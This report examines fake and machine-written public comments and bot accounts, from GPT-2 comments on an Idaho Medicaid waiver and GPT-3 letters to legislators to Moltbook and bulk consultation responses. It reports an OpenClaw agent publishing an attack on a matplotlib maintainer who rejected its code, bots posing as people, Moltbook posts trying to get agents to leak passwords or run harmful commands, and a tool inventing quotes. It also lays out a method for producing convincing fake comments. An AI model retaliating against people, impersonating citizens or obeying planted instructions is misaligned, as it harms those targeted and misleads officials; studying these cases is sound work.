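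Richard Pierce, another senior fellow of the conference, put the objection most strongly in a statement attached to its 2021 recommendation. He blamed the whole problem on a mistaken public belief that rulemaking is a vote. People comment on their own initiative or because a campaign asks them to, so the totals cannot measure public opinion, and he thought they should play no part in the decision. If Pierce is right, fake comments waste money and staff time but cannot corrupt a rule that an agency makes properly.

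In her reply in the same Administrative Conference of the United States document, Mendelson accepts that rulemaking is not a vote. But the Act invites "data, views, or arguments", and she argues that views are relevant wherever a statute asks an agency to weigh values. Scientists can establish whether a species is endangered without knowing who likes it, but an agency needs people's views to judge how much an accessible bathroom matters to the dignity of wheelchair users, and it matters whether the commenter uses a wheelchair. A large volume of comments can also warn an agency about resistance it has not noticed. For example, the Coast Guard planned live-fire zones on the Great Lakes in the early 2000s, thought the risk minimal, and eventually abandoned the plan. Mendelson says it would have learned of the resistance sooner if it had seriously asked the public.

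Mendelson wants agencies to treat a flood of comments as a reason to investigate, not as a vote. Fake comments can still do harm this way. They can send an agency looking for opposition that does not exist, and a false identity can give a comment undeserved authority. Pierce's rule avoids both problems, but it also disregards the volume of genuine comments.

The best evidence on actual harm supports part of each argument. In *Do fake online comments pose a threat to regulatory policymaking?*, Handan-Nader (2022) combined a search algorithm with a neural language model to compare nearly 24 million comments with those cited in the FCC's final order. Fake comments outnumbered the others three to one, but the regulators still cited much of the relevant information, mostly by relying on interest groups, as they always had. The fake comments may have distorted the signal about how many constituents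 cared.

That finding is less reassuring for people who do not belong to an interest group. Randolph May, who had filed in every net neutrality proceeding for fifteen years, said that the volume of comments often made it nearly impossible to search the record for useful material. Clyburn, in a dissent that Vice quoted, said that the order cited "not even one consumer comment".

The fakes almost certainly did not change the vote. The commission approved the repeal in December 2017, and Balla, a political scientist who studies mass comment campaigns, had attributed the expected 3-to-2 result to the commission's Republican majority. The industry group still paid for comments because, according to its documents, it wanted "volume and intellectual cover" for Pai. That kind of cover depends on journalists and politicians, who do count comments.

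Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, describe how the federal government's main comment site let anyone who attached a file say how many people it represented, up to 999,999, and added that number to the public total. As a test, they raised one docket's count from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters had said that a proposal on research grants received 500,000 comments, when the true figure was about 164,000. On 4 September, the agency that runs the site removed the question about how many people a file represented.

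Congress has concentrated on whether humans submit the comments. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026), which calls mass comments "a vital part of the regulatory process", would make agencies verify this, according to the Office of Rep. Clay Higgins, its sponsor. A House committee approved it by 24 votes to 19 in July 2026. The check might have stopped the Californian student's software, but a lead generator could pass it by paying someone to file comments by hand under other people's names.

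## GPT-2 comments on Medicaid and GPT-3 letters to legislators

Kao could recover the net neutrality template because 1.3 million comments shared a sentence frame, which text from a language model lacks. Within three years of the net neutrality vote, researchers had sent language-model text to a federal agency and to every state legislature in the United States to see whether anyone would notice. Their models have long been superseded, so the results show what early neural text could do.

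### Comments on Idaho's Medicaid waiver

Max Weiss, a Harvard undergraduate, spent the summer of 2019 campaigning for the expansion of Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for Americans on low incomes. Advocacy groups were working hard to collect good comments from the public, and he realised that a program could produce any number of them. "This would be bad for democracy," he says in the Harvard Gazette's *How I hacked the government (it was easier than you may think)*. He decided to try it as a demonstration.

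Idaho had asked the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which oversees Medicaid, for a waiver that would let it require some Medicaid recipients to report on their work. CMS took comments from 3 October to 2 November 2019. Comments on these waivers carry more weight than most because CMS must reject a waiver that does not advance Medicaid's objectives, and courts had already blocked similar waivers in three states where officials had neglected comments on that point.

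Weiss, in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* (2019), describes how he made the text:

1. He downloaded 18,896 public comments on earlier waiver requests from 17 states.
2. He deleted duplicates and cut form letters into separate sentences, so that the model would not simply learn to recite them. He also replaced other states' details with Idaho's. Every major city became Boise, and every governor became Little, after Idaho's Brad Little.
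3. He trained the smallest version of GPT-2 further on the resulting 23,472 texts. It had 124 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets.
4. The model generated 179,034 different comments. He read 2,082 of them and kept the 1,001 that were most coherent and relevant.

Most of the generated comments opposed the waiver, as did most of the real comments in the training text. Some argued that people would lose coverage, or that the paperwork would cost the state money. Others included invented personal details. In one, the supposed author had been a social worker for over 35 years, and in another, the author's daughter had lost her job a week after her termination.

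A program filed the 1,001 comments over four days, and they made up 55.3% of the 1,810 that CMS received. On the first working day after the deadline, Weiss told the agency which ones were his and withdrew them, so they had no part in the decision.

### Could readers tell?

The paper's full title ends with the claim that such submissions "Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions". Weiss tested this on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Respondents first judged six comments, including three machine-written ones that he had picked because they were obviously incoherent or irrelevant. Of 198 people, the 108 who got at least five right each went on to judge 20 more, drawn at random from 50 of the submitted machine comments and 50 that other people had filed, all under 500 characters. They could earn a bonus for accuracy.

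The readers were right 49.63% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 47.68% to 51.58%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. They labeled 67% of the human comments and 69% of the machine comments as human. There doesn't seem to have been a skilled group among them, since the standard deviation of their scores was 10.4 percentage points, close to the roughly 11 points expected from pure guessing on 20 comments.

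That is good evidence about paid strangers judging one short comment at a time, but the claim in the title is much broader. The respondents' only training was the six screening comments, which probably taught them to look for nonsense. Weiss had already removed the nonsense by discarding about half of what he read. The human comments still had their typos, stray brackets and capital letters. One began with "[Insert Comment Here]", probably left over from a campaign group's form, and only 29% of respondents thought a person had sent it. An official who handles these comments for a living would probably have recognised it at once. Respondents spent only 13.5 seconds on each comment, although those who took longer did no better.

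An official reading any one comment would also see the other 1,809. Two of the machine comments printed in the paper open with the same sentence, about a waiver "which has problems as it is currently written". Others mention "the ID Medicaid program" or a career "in ID", which look like leftovers from swapping state names. The machine's comments arrived at an average of about 240 a day, and the 809 others at 26. These signs don't prove that a program wrote the comments, since a campaign group's supporters also share sentences and write in the same week. But they would have given a careful reader a reason to look further, and the survey left them all out.

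Nextgov's *How AI-powered bots could drive the conversation on pending federal regs* reported that simple tools could now fool "humans and computers alike". Weiss did not test detection software, which might well have done better than his respondents. He generated the comments at a temperature of 0.7, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. The program raises each word's probability to the power of 1/0.7 and rescales the results to add up to 1, so two candidate words with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 move to about 0.88 and 0.12. The text then contains fewer of the odd choices that readers notice, but it is also more predictable, and software can measure predictability. A paper from the month before Weiss's put the general point in its title, *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (2019).

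The survey supports the narrower but worrying conclusion that a student with modest coding skills, a free model and less than $100 could produce comments that a casual reader would accept, if he read through the output and threw half of it away. Weiss thought software could also do the selecting, by checking for key terms and good grammar, but he did not try it.

### Letters to state legislators

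In 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, ran a larger experiment to test whether a campaign could mislead legislators about what their constituents cared about. They published it in 2023. Students drafted left-wing and right-wing letters on gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. Using 12 of these letters as training examples, GPT-3 wrote 100 new ones for each position on each issue, according to *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails* (Blackwood, 2023).

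The researchers sent 32,398 emails to more than 7,100 state legislators, four or five to each, in a random mixture of student-written and machine-written letters. According to Gothamist's *Politicians can’t tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents* (2023), the researchers made up the senders' names by combining common first names and surnames from government lists. The project went through an extra ethics review because of the deception, and the researchers told the legislators about it afterwards.

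Legislators answered 17.3% of the student letters and 15.4% of GPT-3's. Kreps and Kriner give the results by issue in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*:

| Issue | Replies to GPT-3's letters compared with the students' |
|---|---|
| Gun control, health care | Virtually identical |
| Education | Higher, but not by a statistically significant amount |
| Policing, reproductive rights, taxes | Lower, by about 4 percentage points |

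The overall gap of 1.9 points is small but probably not due to chance. The margin of error is roughly 0.8 points if each kind of letter made up half the emails. For a single issue it is about 2 points, so the "virtually identical" reply rates on gun control could still differ by as much as the overall rates do. The usual reply rate is about 17%, so a gap of 4 points means that GPT-3's letters on those three issues were nearly a quarter less likely to get a reply.

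### What a reply measures

Kreps and Kriner reasoned that a busy legislator would ignore a message that was clearly robotic or nonsensical and answer one that seemed to come from a real constituent. Political scientists have long used reply rates in this way, for example by sending emails under Hispanic, Black or Muslim names to test for discrimination. In those studies only the name varies, so it can explain a difference in replies. Kreps and Kriner's letters differed throughout, so GPT-3's might have received fewer replies because they were duller or vaguer, even if nobody suspected a machine.

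The comparison also included no letters from real constituents. Cornell undergraduates wrote the human letters about other people's districts, and these also went out under invented names. In The New Republic's *Here’s What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians*, a former congressman reports why some legislators ignored emails. Some did not recognize the name or saw no sign that the writer lived locally. One, from a less affluent district, said that his constituents "write like they talk" and that the machine letters were too formal. Most of these reasons would also have applied to the students' letters. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-3 could nearly match strangers pretending to be constituents, but it did not measure how either would compare with real constituents.

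A reply also doesn't prove that the legislator believed the letter. One GPT-3 letter on gun control introduced its writer as Rebecca Johnson, a single father with a daughter. The legislator who received it wrote back in agreement about gun rights, asked whether the name was really Rebecca, and requested a meeting in person. By the study's measure, this reply counts as a success for GPT-3, even though the legislator had noticed the mistake. Other legislators were less wary. One thanked "Margaret", supposedly a 15-year-old whose friend had had an abortion, for her support on reproductive health care.

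Most of the student letters got no reply, but an unanswered letter can still have an effect. The former congressman recalls that his briefing notes before a vote usually included a tally of constituents' emails and calls. If an office counts a machine-written letter in such a tally, the campaign has achieved its aim even without a reply. The experiment did not measure what offices counted, or whether any legislator's view or vote changed.

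Later accounts have tended to drop these qualifications. Gothamist's title states that politicians cannot tell the difference, and Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich (2025), in *The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication*, cite the experiment as showing that legislators "largely cannot distinguish" the two kinds of message. But the legislators were not asked to distinguish them and had no particular reason to suspect a bot, whereas Weiss's respondents knew that some of the comments came from one and were trying to find them. The letters' accuracy also seems to have mattered little. Kreps and Kriner noted that GPT-3 struggled to keep the politics of right-wing letters on gun control consistent, yet gun control is one of the issues where replies were about equal.

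(Telling the letters apart is evidently not easy for anyone. Brookings and The New Republic both print the same two openings from letters on gun control, one about an appalling television interview and one about the pandemic, and they disagree about which one the machine wrote.)

### After templates

The 2017 net neutrality comments came from form letters and templates, though Blackwood's article, a university press release, attributes them to language models. Near-duplicate clustering exposed those comments, but it finds few matches among comments written by a language model because, as Kreps told Gothamist, "every output is unique". Weiss's repeated opening sentence is an exception, and it probably came from the form letters in his training data.

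Regulators still define mass comments by shared wording. The Comment Integrity and Management Act, the 2026 bill in the U.S. House, would have agencies label mass comments, which it defines as "identical, or substantively identical" submissions from different signatories. Weiss's comments made many different arguments in different words, so most would probably not receive that label. The bill separately defines computer-generated comments as those whose substance comes mainly from software, but it prescribes no test for them. Each agency would set its own policy, and the government's auditors would have two years to recommend how to identify such comments and to estimate how common they are.

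A comment's arguments may be a better sign of machine authorship than its wording. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) gave several models, including GPT-5, proposed rules from 558 real proceedings and compared their feedback with the public's comments. Without special prompting, most of the models' stylistic habits matched some human commenter's, but fewer than a third of their claims did. GPT-5 mini, a smaller model, opposed a proposal outright in 5% of its claims and drew on personal experience in under 1%, compared with 30% and 6% for people. A batch of comments that all politely suggest amendments would look odd in most dockets. However, the researchers had asked for feedback on a rule, whereas a campaign would tell the model which side to take. Weiss's much weaker model opposed the waiver and told personal stories because the real comments it had learned from did.

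Kreps and Kriner point out that officials have treated the effort of composing a letter as a sign that the writer cares. Machine-written text also weakens that sign. In a later survey experiment, *Whose Voice Counts?*, Arsenault and Kreps (2026) had people draft public comments with and without a language model's help. The help made writing easier at every level of education, and the comments received higher quality ratings, but the writers understood the policy no better. Such help could benefit people whose sincere views officials would otherwise overlook because of clumsy prose, though it also makes a polished comment weaker evidence that its author understood the proposal.

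There is little sign so far that machine-written comments are flooding specialist proceedings. The Technology Policy Institute's post *AI Isn’t Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)*, which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote from a researcher's prompts, reports running the detector Pangram on 144 comments in two recent FCC proceedings. Pangram classified 131 as fully human and two as fully machine-written. One of those in between, from the satellite company Embratel, scored close to zero in its opening sections and above 50% in most of the more formulaic later ones, so lawyers may have written the argument and used a model for the routine parts. Most of the filers were companies, trade associations and advocacy groups, which sign their own names and have little use for invented supporters. A contested proposal that attracts the general public would be a much better place to look for machine-written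 comments.

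## Language-model accounts in forums, from Reddit in 2020 to the agents of 2026

Since 2020 people have connected language models to forum accounts, and investigators have usually learned more from an account's history than from any single post. The history shows readers how often the account posts, at what hours, and what else it has written, whereas a public comment usually arrives alone.

### A GPT-3 account on Reddit, 2020

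In the autumn of 2020 an account named thegentlemetre began posting answers generated by GPT-3 on r/AskReddit, a forum with more than 30 million members. The Next Web's *Someone let a GPT-3 bot loose on Reddit* (2020) reported that the account posted about once a minute for more than a week. Press reports did not name its operator.

Other users replied to the bot as they would to a person. Some of its comments received hundreds of upvotes, according to The Independent's *Bot posing as human fooled people on Reddit for an entire week*. The most popular comment was a story about people living in elevator shafts. When someone asked what scared users more than dying, the bot wrote that nothing really did, then added, "I guess I could be scared of the uncertainty of fear itself." Most of its comments were harmless, but it also posted about suicide.

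The account's posting speed gave it away. "How does this user post so many large, deep posts so rapidly," another user asked. Gizmodo Australia noted that some of the long replies came within a minute of the question. A fast typist manages perhaps 80 words a minute, so a person could write only a few sentences in that time, even without pausing to read or think.

The software engineer Philip Winston saw the user's remark, read the account's comments, and thought they resembled GPT-3's output. He matched them to text from Philosopher AI, a GPT-3 tool for answering tongue-in-cheek philosophical questions. The tool's developer did not allow automated use and blocked the bot, which then stopped posting, according to the futures consultancy 311 Institute.

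The wording helped Winston identify the model, but only after the posting rate had given him a reason to look. The block was the strongest evidence, because a person would have had no reason to stop posting when a website cut off a program.

### GPT-4chan, 2022

Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher with a YouTube channel, further trained GPT-J, a publicly available language model, on posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, known as /pol/. *Automated Trolling*, an academic case study, describes the board as an incubator for misogyny, racism and conspiracy theories. Mellor (2022), in *This breaches every principle of human research ethics*, puts the training data at 134.5 million posts from three and a half years. Kilcher then used the model to run ten bots on the same board. Over about two days they made more than 30,000 posts, none labeled as coming from a bot.

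Posters on /pol/ are anonymous, so users could not look up a poster's history. But the board shows a country flag beside each post, and one of the bots appeared under the flag of the Seychelles, a small island nation. The flag let users connect the bot's posts, and they noticed the flood from there and began speculating about who or what was behind it.

The wording was a much weaker clue, because the model had learned from the board's own posts and readers there were used to strange and abusive replies. Mark V. Shaney's nonsense had stood out on net.singles because the posts around it made sense.

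Kilcher revealed the experiment in a video and posted the model for download on Hugging Face, which later blocked access to it. On 21 June 2022 the Stanford professors Percy Liang and Rob Reich circulated a statement condemning the deployment, according to The Gradient, an online magazine about AI. By 5 July it had 360 signatures, including that of Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks.

The signatories accepted that training a model on toxic speech could be reasonable, for example to detect such speech. They objected to Kilcher posting the model's output among people who did not know a program had written it. The title of Mellor's article quotes an expert who complained that Kilcher had experimented on people. Kreps and Kriner's deception of state legislators had at least gone through an ethics review. People raised the same objection in 2025, when University of Zurich researchers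 disclosed that they had run unlabeled accounts on Reddit.

Kilcher called the release "a prank and light-hearted trolling". His defenders thought the reaction was out of proportion. Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* called a mass letter against one independent researcher "unnecessary pitchfork behaviour", and the letter's signatories conceded that the field lacked community norms for such releases. The 30,000 hateful posts may have changed little on a board already full of them, though nobody measured their effect. But the signatories also objected to the deception, and that complaint would stand even if the posts had caused no harm.

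Kilcher also pointed out that his model beat GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test built from common misconceptions. Small models generally did better than large ones on that test at the time, so the result is a poor argument for training on 4chan.

### Moltbook, 2026

On Reddit and 4chan, programs had posed as people. On Moltbook, the suspicion was that people were posing as programs.

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a discussion site, laid out like Reddit, for AI agents only. An agent is a language model that chooses and carries out a series of actions, such as posting, with little supervision. Most agents on Moltbook ran on OpenClaw, free software that people install on their own computers. *OpenClaw and Moltbook* (Binns, 2026) credits the software to a single developer, Peter Steinberger. The owner connects OpenClaw to a language model and writes plain-English files that set the agent's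 personality and interests. A timer called the heartbeat wakes the agent every few hours to read the site and decide whether to post.

Within days the agents seemed to be debating their own consciousness, writing manifestos against humanity and founding a crustacean-themed religion called Crustafarianism. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity".

The site claimed over 2.8 million agents but only about 1.5 million posts on its front page, which is reproduced in *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026). De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, found about 185,000 agents that had been active, fewer than 7% of the number claimed. Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026), in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, collected posts and comments up to mid-June and counted 181,585 agents. Only 30,076 of those had kept to a regular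 schedule and produced at least ten posts or comments.

When the site claimed 1.5 million agents, researchers at the security firm Wiz found its database open to anyone, with records of about 17,000 human accounts behind those agents.

#### How much did people steer?

People steered every agent in the sense that they wrote its instructions. It is harder to know how often they also told an agent what to post, or posted in its name. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to estimate this from the timing of posts. An agent left to its heartbeat should post at fairly even intervals, whereas a person can prompt it at any time.

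For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their mean. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give a score of about 0.2, while gaps of 1, 1, 13 and 1 hours have the same mean but give 1.5. Li treated accounts scoring under 0.5 as autonomous and those scoring over 1 as human-influenced. Most accounts had too few posts to classify. Of the 9,838 with at least five posts, 15.3% were classified as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced, and the rest fell in between.

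The idea is sensible, but the 54.8% is uncertain. Li had no accounts known to be human-prompted or autonomous to check the method against. The site also went offline for about two days after the Wiz discovery. An agent that posted every four hours except during the outage, with twenty four-hour gaps and one of 44 hours, would score above 1.4, so the result depends heavily on how the calculation treats the outage.

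Li's main check is the restart, because owners had to log their agents in again by hand. But the paper is inconsistent about which accounts returned first. In one passage, the irregular accounts came back first because people were operating them. In another, the regular accounts resumed before the human operators did.

Li also searched posts for promotional phrases and other signs of human prompting, and found no significant association between these and the timing scores. Li concludes that timing and content capture different kinds of human involvement, but the same result would appear if one or both did not capture human involvement at all.

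Bursts of activity are better evidence. In *When Agents Talk*, 10a Labs (2026) found spam campaigns that peaked at about 5,000 posts in one minute, which a heartbeat of several hours would not produce. Li found that four accounts had written about a third of the comments collected up to 5 February, nearly all of them on that day. When two or more of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between them was 12 seconds. Their comments were more varied in wording than those of ordinary agents, so searching for repeated text would have been the wrong way to find them.

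The origins of the religion and the talk of consciousness are less clear. Li traced the first posts on each to accounts with irregular timing, and both topics became less common after the restart. Human prompting is therefore likely, though this conclusion is subject to the weaknesses of the timing score. At least one supposedly emergent habit, the agents' frequent writing about "my human", has a simpler explanation, because the site's own instructions suggested sharing "something you helped your human with today".

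In interviews, owners described more ordinary kinds of steering. One had set his agent to talk about food prices, noticed that it was "always responding to the same stuff", and added finance to its topics. Another did not much mind what his agent wrote as long as it earned karma, the site's approval points. Of the 53 owners Lai and colleagues surveyed, about 94% had changed their agent's setup, and two-thirds made changes at least weekly. The survey invited owners of agents whose posts stood out from the rest, and fewer than one in five replied, so a typical owner may well steer less.

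The agents rarely held conversations. In Li's data, almost 94% of comments replied directly to a post, not to another comment. When one agent commented on another's post, the second reciprocated about 1% of the time, compared with 20 to 30% in human social networks.

Agents' posts also varied less over a week than people's did. Lai and colleagues converted each post into a vector, much as Kao had done with comments, and measured how far apart one account's posts were within a week. The average distance was 0.49 for agents and 0.79 for Reddit users, compared with about 0.89 for two unrelated Reddit posts. In the groups they compared, every agent's posts varied less than the median human's. Some of the gap must come from subject matter, since agents on Moltbook often write about being agents. These accounts also weren't trying to pass for people. Still, the comparison shows how a set of posts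 can contain a pattern that no single post does.

A final difference from the earlier forums is that Moltbook's readers can act on what they read. 10a Labs classified 1.48% of some 229,000 posts as malicious, including attempts to steal passwords or get agents to run harmful commands. (Its headline figure of 18% harmful posts is mostly a loose category of "manipulative" writing, where the reviewers disagreed most with the classifier.)

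### The agent and the matplotlib maintainer, 2026

In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. The project had reserved the task for newcomers learning to contribute, and the account's website said it was an OpenClaw agent. The agent then published a blog post of about 1,100 words accusing Shambaugh of prejudice and "gatekeeping", and linked to the post in the discussion of the change.

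People could tell without a detector that the account was a machine's. Willison (2026) also pointed out the row of crustacean emoji in its profile, which is common among OpenClaw agents. It was unclear whether a person had told the agent to attack.

In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on his blog, Shambaugh reconstructed the timing from the records of GitHub, where the project keeps its code. The account worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the attack eight hours in. He took this as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. The records are strong evidence that a program was doing the work, but they do not rule out a short message from the operator an hour before the attack.

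The operator came forward anonymously some days later, describing the agent as a "social experiment" in contributing to scientific software. The operator said they had told it to find bugs, fix them and blog about its work, and had answered its questions with lines like "you respond, dont ask me". They denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was posted, though one sentence of the denial reads "I did tell it what to say", presumably with a "not" missing. The agent had switched between models from several companies, so it is unclear which model wrote the post.

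The operator also shared the file that set the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions and not to "stand down", but also not to be an asshole. It did not mention retaliation. The agent was allowed to edit the file, and the operator did not know when some of the more combative lines had appeared, so the agent may have written them.

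Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent had acted without direction, 20% that the operator had ordered or approved the attack, and 5% that a person had only pretended to be an agent. As evidence that it had acted without direction, he cited the timing, the speed of the research and the agent's later apology, which a troll would have had little reason to write. He also noted that the agent's posts had the bold type, lists and headings common in machine-written text, while the operator's statement rambled and contained spelling mistakes. But the operator was anonymous and could have invented the whole account, including the file.

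He cited Li's study for the 5% possibility, as an estimate that humans posing as bots produced 54% of Moltbook's activity. Li had actually measured the share of frequent posters with irregular timing.

Gizmodo was more skeptical. It found an earlier post on the agent's blog that looked like a template, with blanks for each day's topic, and took it as a sign that someone was telling the agent how to blog. The operator's statement is consistent with that, but telling an agent to write about bug fixes is very different from telling it to attack a maintainer.

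Shambaugh's 75% estimate seems reasonable, though he was the target of the post and the key witness is anonymous. The AI Village published logs that let Willison reconstruct how the email to Rob Pike was sent, almost minute by minute. For MJ Rathbun, the only record is on GitHub, and it shows the agent's actions but not any instructions it received.

The attack persuaded some readers. Shambaugh roughly estimated that a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, usually where someone had linked to its blog rather than to his account or the full discussion. The technology site Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. It withdrew the article, as 404 Media reported, and apologized. Shambaugh's blog blocks AI programs from reading it, and he guessed that a chatbot had invented the quotes when it could not open the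 page.

The agent apologized too, but left the attack online and kept submitting code to other projects. Its operator let it run for six days after the post and never explained why. The agent stopped when Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down. By then the matplotlib maintainers had decided that the speed improvement was too fragile to be worth having, regardless of who wrote it.

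## Bulk responses to consultations in Britain and California

An official handling a consultation has only what the form or mail server recorded, with no posting history to look through as there is on a forum. In Britain in 2023 and in southern California in 2025, officials noticed that huge numbers of responses had arrived in bulk, and headlines later attributed both cases to AI. The evidence of bulk submission is strong in both, but the evidence that a language model wrote the Californian responses is weak, and the British responses contained no written text.

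### The British consultation on vapes

Between 12 October and 6 December 2023, the Department of Health and Social Care asked the public about plans to ban tobacco sales to anyone born from 2009 onwards and to make vapes less appealing to children. According to the UK government's report on the results, *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024), the department counted 118,756 responses and concluded that bots had submitted 90,835 of them. It analysed only the other 27,921. Of those respondents who answered the question on disposable vapes, 79.6% wanted restrictions and 18% did not.

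The number of bots was therefore public by early 2024. *The UK Tobacco and Vapes Bill (2023/4)*, a study of how tobacco and nicotine companies argued against the plans, mentioned it in passing. Public health researchers Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath then studied the contents of the discarded responses and published their findings in the journal *Tobacco Control* in October 2026.

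Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) describes 90,835 flagged responses to a form with 71 questions and 27 boxes for written answers. All of them contained only multiple-choice selections, and all but two answered just three questions. Over 99.9% of those opposed restrictions on disposable vapes, and almost all gave social media as where they had heard about the consultation.

A short script that fills in a web form can submit responses in bulk, and such scripts are much older than language models. The sender may have had a chatbot write the script, but the responses could not show that. Bowthorpe (2026), in *Most responses to smoking bill consultation ‘generated by AI bots’*, nevertheless told doctors that artificial intelligence had created them. The University of Bath's announcement of the study, *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health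 consultation* (2026), uses "bot-generated" and "automated", which fit the evidence.

### How good was the classification?

The department has not published its full detection method. It reported that the flagged data were incompatible with the path a person takes through the form, and that responses were often duplicated many times and came at high frequency from a few IP addresses (numbers that identify internet connections).

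Duplicate responses are weak evidence of automation here, because two people who tick the same three boxes produce identical responses, and thousands of real opponents of the policy would have ticked the same ones. Better evidence is a response that skipped the form's sequence of pages or combines answers in a way the pages do not allow. A person filling in the form by hand has to follow the pages in order, while a program can send the finished data straight to the server.

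The department called the responses fraudulent, but those signs are only evidence of how they arrived. A campaign website could collect clicks from real people and forward them from its own server, as battleforthenet.com did with letters to the American communications regulator in 2017. That would also produce identical answers at high speed from a few addresses, in a format that nobody could have produced by hand. The department described its identification as unambiguous, and its logs might rule out this explanation, but nobody outside can check. It refused Maani and Gilmore's first request for the responses on grounds of cost, and a narrower one under exemptions for national security and law enforcement. It eventually released a summary table and a file of answers, without the technical data behind the classification.

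The conclusion about public support can survive a fair amount of error. Maani and Gilmore calculated that 81.3% of respondents would have appeared to oppose restrictions if the department had counted everything. That figure implies about 26,800 answers to the question from people the department accepted as genuine, roughly 21,300 of them for restrictions and 4,800 against. For opponents to outnumber supporters, more than 16,500 of the flagged responses, or 18%, would have to be genuine. This seems unlikely, though it would be easier to rule out if somebody independent had seen the logs. (The people who respond to a consultation are not a random sample of the country either, so 79.6% measures opinion only among those who took part.)

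### Who sent them?

Maani and Gilmore could not identify the sender or a sponsor. They thought the scale and uniformity of the responses suggested a coordinated campaign, consistent with earlier tobacco industry efforts. As an example of those efforts, they cited a British consultation on plain cigarette packaging, in which campaigns produced 665,989 of the 668,433 responses.

The department's figures give some reason for caution about that suggestion. Its form required respondents to declare any links to the tobacco industry, and 307 did. Of those who answered the question on disposable vapes, 64% wanted restrictions. Respondents with declared links were therefore not united against the policy, but this does not rule out a covert campaign by tobacco companies, since people running one would be unlikely to declare their links. The form did not ask about links to the vaping industry, and sellers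 of disposable vapes had an obvious motive to oppose restrictions.

According to the University of Bath, nobody had documented automated interference on this scale in an official public health consultation before. Whether that is true depends on how one counts Max Weiss's 2019 experiment on Idaho's Medicaid waiver, in which a language model wrote about a thousand comments, more than half of the total.

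None of the signs the department described involved the content of an answer, so adding machine-written paragraphs would not have hidden the bots. A sender who used many addresses and spread the responses over eight weeks would have been harder to catch, with or without a language model. If such a sender had also filled in the text boxes, the department's analysis of written answers would probably not have exposed the fake responses. It grouped individuals' answers by their characteristic words, and officials then read samples to name the themes, which is a way to find out what people think but not whether the respondents are real.

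### Emails to the South Coast air district

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board considered two rules to reduce sales of gas furnaces and water heaters. The rules would have set manufacturers targets for selling electric heat pumps and charged them a fee on each gas appliance, starting at $50 for a water heater and $100 for a furnace. The district estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 premature deaths.

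Agency insiders said an agenda item usually drew only a handful of comments. This time more than 20,000 emails arrived opposing the rules, which the board rejected by 7 votes to 5.

The emails came through CiviClick, a Washington company that calls itself "the first and best AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired the company. He is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, a public opponent of the rules, but he would not tell reporters who paid for the campaign.

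The *Los Angeles Times* uncovered the connection through public records requests. GovTech republished its report as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, but the report acknowledges that it was not clear how the campaign had used AI. CiviClick's website offered AI help with writing messages, so that supporters could send individual letters instead of copies of one form letter, but that does not show that the campaign used this feature.

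Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, later denied that the company had used AI in this campaign. In an earlier sponsored article in a trade magazine, he had explained the number of emails by saying the company contacted over half a million people in the region from a database of advocates. That would mean about one email for every 25 people contacted, which is possible without machine-written text. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, was highly skeptical of the denial and thought it made an investigation more important.

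The district found the emails' language patterns and metadata suspicious, but it did not conclude that AI had written them. Staff found one email thanking Wayne Nastri, the agency's executive officer, for opposing a rule that his own agency had drafted. Several messages came from one CiviClick address under different people's names. Neither detail shows that a language model was used, because ordinary campaign software could produce both. A platform that sends mail for its users might well use a shared address, and a form letter sent to the wrong official could explain the thanks to Nastri.

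### What five replies can show

The district's cybersecurity team wrote to 172 people named on the emails and asked whether they had sent a comment or authorized someone to send one. Of the five who replied, two confirmed their emails and three knew nothing about them.

Five replies, three of them denials, are too few to give a reliable estimate of how many of the 20,000 emails were false. Applying the 60% rate to all of them would give 12,000, but even if the five were a random sample of all the named senders, the 95% confidence interval for the share of denials would run from about 15% to 95%. They are unlikely to be a random sample, because people whose names appeared on letters they never sent have a good reason to answer. People who clicked a button months earlier might ignore the question or have forgotten doing it, and invented people cannot answer. Without any assumptions about the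 167 who did not reply, the share of false attributions among the 172 could be anywhere from about 2% to 99%.

Writing to more people would not have solved this. An estimate accurate to within five percentage points needs roughly 385 replies, and at the same response rate the district would have had to contact about 13,000 people to get them. The margin of error would have been smaller, but the estimate would still have left out the 97% who did not reply.

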